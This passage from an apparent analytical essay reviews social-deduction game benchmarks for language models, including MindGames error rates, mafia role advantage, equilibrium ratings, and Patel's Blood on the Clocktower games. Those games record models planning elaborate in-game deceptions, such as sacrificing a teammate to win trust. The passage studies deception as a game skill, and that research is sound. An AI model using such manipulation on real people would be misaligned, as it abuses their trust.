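The small-model division also ranked only seven agents in its final table, and each game needs six, so the same agents met repeatedly. The fifth-place agent made errors in 111 of its 132 games, which alone would have distorted most of the other agents' records. Errors were common among larger models too. The small-model division accounts for only about a sixth of the 882 games, so roughly 40% of the remaining games must have contained an error.

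The organisers propose a rule of thumb for other contests: if more than about 30% of games contain an error, and the median game cut short by an error ends before half its expected length, the ranking mainly measures how well agents survive other agents' errors. They say this describes Secret Mafia. Codenames also has a high error rate, but its games normally take fewer turns, and they think its ranking reflects both skill and error avoidance.

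This rule is a useful warning sign, but the organisers chose its thresholds after seeing the results of these four games, so it still needs testing on others. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no recorded errors partly because its software turns invalid moves into cooperation, and a contest run this way would pass the test however often its agents failed to answer. The substitution also rewards opponents who betray. In2AI's entry in the small-model division won 98% of its Prisoner's Dilemma games, and it would be worth checking the published logs to see how many of its opponents' moves were genuine.

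The organisers have published MG-Ref, a fixed set of opponents for testing future agents. The opponents are leading agents from the small-model division, three for the three-game track and four for Secret Mafia. A new agent plays 198 games against them on a set schedule, and only its own rating changes. This makes results comparable between teams and prevents agents from collecting points from weak opponents, as some had done on the open ladder.

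MG-Ref's agents are all small models from 2025, however, and current frontier models may beat them too often for the results to show which frontier model is stronger. The agents' ratings for Secret Mafia also come from the error-ridden final stage, which will partly distort the ratings of new agents.

### Why the mafia usually wins

The organisers measured role advantage as an agent's win rate in one role minus its average win rate across all roles. No role had a consistent advantage in Codenames, but in Secret Mafia agents won more often as mafiosi than in any other role. Every version of one team's agent won between 88% and 96% of its test games as a mafioso, while its win rate on the village side rose from 16% to 60% as the team improved the agent.

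The rules explain much of this difference. The mafia wins as soon as it equals the other side in number. It starts with two players against four and kills one on the first night, so if the group eliminates the wrong player the next day, the game ends at two against two. If the doctor never saves anyone and the group always eliminates somebody at random, the village must eliminate one mafioso from five players and then the other from three, which has a probability of 2/5 × 1/3, or 13%. The mafia would therefore win 87% of games without deceiving anyone.

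A win rate of 88% as a mafioso is therefore hardly evidence of skilful deception, and the improvement on the village side is more informative. The organisers recommend reporting results separately for each role. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* does this for Werewolf, giving each of seven models one rating as a werewolf and another as a villager. *WOLF*, another Werewolf benchmark, separately measures how well models deceive and how well they detect deception.

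A poor result as a mafioso is just as hard to interpret. Several MindGames teams found their models reluctant to lie outright, possibly because of training for honesty. Some agents also gave themselves away by including their private reasoning in a public message. One team solved this by having the model mark its private reasoning so that the software could remove it.

### Kaggle's equilibrium rating

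Google's Game Arena, which hosted the poker knockout, also ranks models at Werewolf. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) presents the game as a test of probabilistic reasoning, communication and collaboration. Kelly adds that the game lets researchers study deception safely, since a model must deceive in one role and detect deception in another. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, both made by Google, led the 22 January 2026 ranking.

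The ranking gives each model an "equilibrium rating", which almost certainly does not measure how close the model comes to equilibrium play. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) had already described a method of this name, developed at Google DeepMind. The paper applied it to chatbots' answers to prompts, so Kaggle must have adapted the details if it uses this method, but the basic idea applies to any contest between models.

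The method treats the evaluation itself as a game. Imaginary players each choose a model to represent them, and their payoffs depend on how the chosen models do against each other. A computer finds an equilibrium x of this game, which is usually a mix of several models. The rating of model a is then

rating(a) = u(a, x₋ᵢ) − u(x)

Here u(x) is what the player earns at equilibrium, and u(a, x₋ᵢ) is what the player would earn by switching to model a while everyone else stayed with the equilibrium. At a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by switching, so the highest possible rating is 0. Models in the equilibrium mix get 0, and weaker ones get negative ratings.

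For example, suppose three programs play rock-paper-scissors, and one always chooses Rock, one Paper and one Scissors. The equilibrium uses each program a third of the time, and all three have a rating of 0. A fourth program that lost to all of them would have a rating of −1.

Now suppose someone enters seven more copies of "always Scissors". "Always Rock" then wins eight of its nine matches and "always Paper" loses eight of nine, although neither has changed. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) points out that adding copies can shift Elo ratings in this way. The equilibrium rating doesn't shift, because the eight copies share the third that one program had before, and every program still gets 0. This is useful on a public leaderboard, where companies often enter several similar versions of a model.

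The example also shows that a high rating is little evidence of equilibrium play. "Always Rock" gets the highest possible rating, even though no rock-paper-scissors strategy is more exploitable. Similarly, a model with a high Werewolf rating is a good choice against the other models in the pool, but it may not play optimally.

The calculation is harder for chatbots because Liu, Gemp and colleagues use three imaginary players. One chooses a prompt that separates the models, and the other two choose models to answer it. Such a game can have many equilibria, which would give different ratings. One of their solutions starts from the quantal response equilibrium at λ = 0, where every choice is equally likely, and follows it as λ rises. They count copies of a model as one choice from the start, because entering more copies could otherwise lead to a different equilibrium.

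### Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower is similar to Werewolf but more complicated. Every player has a role with a special power, and good players may receive false information. Evil players know their teammates, one of whom is the Demon. The Demon kills somebody each night, and the good team wins by executing the Demon.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent about $20,000 on having AI models play the game. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, reports 386 games in which copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. It rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which corresponds to winning about 92% of games between the two.

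A gap that large is unlikely to be due to luck, though smaller differences between models might be. If ten models had taken part, two of them could have been assigned to the two teams in 90 ways, and 386 games would allow only about four games per assignment. The gap also combines two abilities, lying as the evil team and finding the liars as the good team, so two models with the same rating could have opposite strengths.

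Using copies of the same model as teammates avoids the problem that TrueSkill has with mixed teams, since each result depends on only two models. But copies are unusually easy to work with because they make the same associations, as the word-matching programs did in Decrypto. Patel's results therefore don't show how well Astra would work with people or other models.

Copies could also make the liars easier to find, because all the good players write in one style and all the evil players write in another. A good player who noticed this could identify the evil team without following the arguments. Carminati and colleagues make a related point about their own model, where the game would be pointless if the good players could agree on a password that the others didn't know, because they would identify each other at once. A shared style could serve as such a password. A tester could check this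 by having a third model rewrite all public messages in a neutral style and seeing whether the good team wins less often.

### What the plots reveal about beliefs

Patel also describes two elaborate deceptions. In one, Astra's evil team played against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon, Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that gets information about who might be evil. Harper's teammate Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him, calling himself "expendable" and noting that an Undertaker, who learns the roles of executed players, might confirm his role. The good team executed Alex, the Undertaker confirmed that he was evil, and everyone trusted Harper until the evil team won.

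In the other game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team and Opus 4.6 the good team. The good players had correctly identified Jules as the Demon. One evil player knew that she would become the new Demon if Jules died, and wrote in her private reasoning that the town "wouldn't have any way to know". She supported executing Jules and proposed that the town execute Harper next if the game didn't end. Harper was the Saint, a good player whose execution makes the evil team win immediately. Harper agreed, confident that Jules's death would end the game.

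Both plans depend on what other players will later believe and why they will be wrong. The players also state the plans in private messages before carrying them out, so the deception was probably not an accident. This is better evidence of belief attribution than a win rate, and much richer than a matrix game could provide.

These are only two games out of 386, and Patel chose them because they were impressive. They don't show how often the models tried such plans or how often the plans failed. Sacrificing a teammate to gain trust is also a standard trick among human players, so a model could have learned it from written accounts of similar games. A tester could check whether Alex's offer depended on the Undertaker by replaying the game from the same point with the Undertaker removed from the list of possible roles. A model that was reasoning about future beliefs should then be less likely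 to offer the sacrifice.

Winning as a villager may require even less reasoning about beliefs. A player can often find a werewolf by checking statements and votes for contradictions, which mostly takes careful record-keeping. In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) argues that a model can do well in two-sided games without considering the other players' aims, because every suspicious sign points to the same hidden team. Mittal therefore added a Jester, who wins by being voted out and so may try to look suspicious.

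Three models from 2024 and 2025 handled this badly. The Jester won 60% to 70% of the games, while the werewolves never won more than 20%. GPT-4.1's werewolves helped vote the Jester out on the first day in 60% to 70% of games. Werewolves know who their teammates are, so they knew that the suspicious player wasn't a werewolf and could have asked why an innocent player would behave like one. They may instead have followed the usual habit of joining any vote against somebody else. However, the 60 games were spread over three models and two conditions, so each percentage is probably based on about ten games.

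Some MindGames teams tried to improve their agents by having them write down beliefs about the other players, with mixed results. One team had an 8-billion-parameter model keep notes and guess each player's role. Its win rate fell from 25% to 17%, but rose to 45% after the team trained it on games by a stronger model. Another team called GPT-5 mini twice per turn, once to estimate the probability of each role and once to choose an action. This system won 70% of its test games, compared with 15% for a single call with a minimal prompt and 32% with better prompts alone. The probability estimates may have helped, but the system also had an extra step for planning its strategy.

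These estimates concern a hidden fact about the game, namely who is a mafioso. To test belief attribution, a tester would also have to ask what one player thinks another player believes. Before each vote, every player could privately state how likely each of the others is to be evil, and the evil players could predict those answers. Comparing the predictions with the answers would measure literal theory of mind. The tester could then tell an evil player that the group's suspicions had shifted, and see whether that player's next lie changed to fit.
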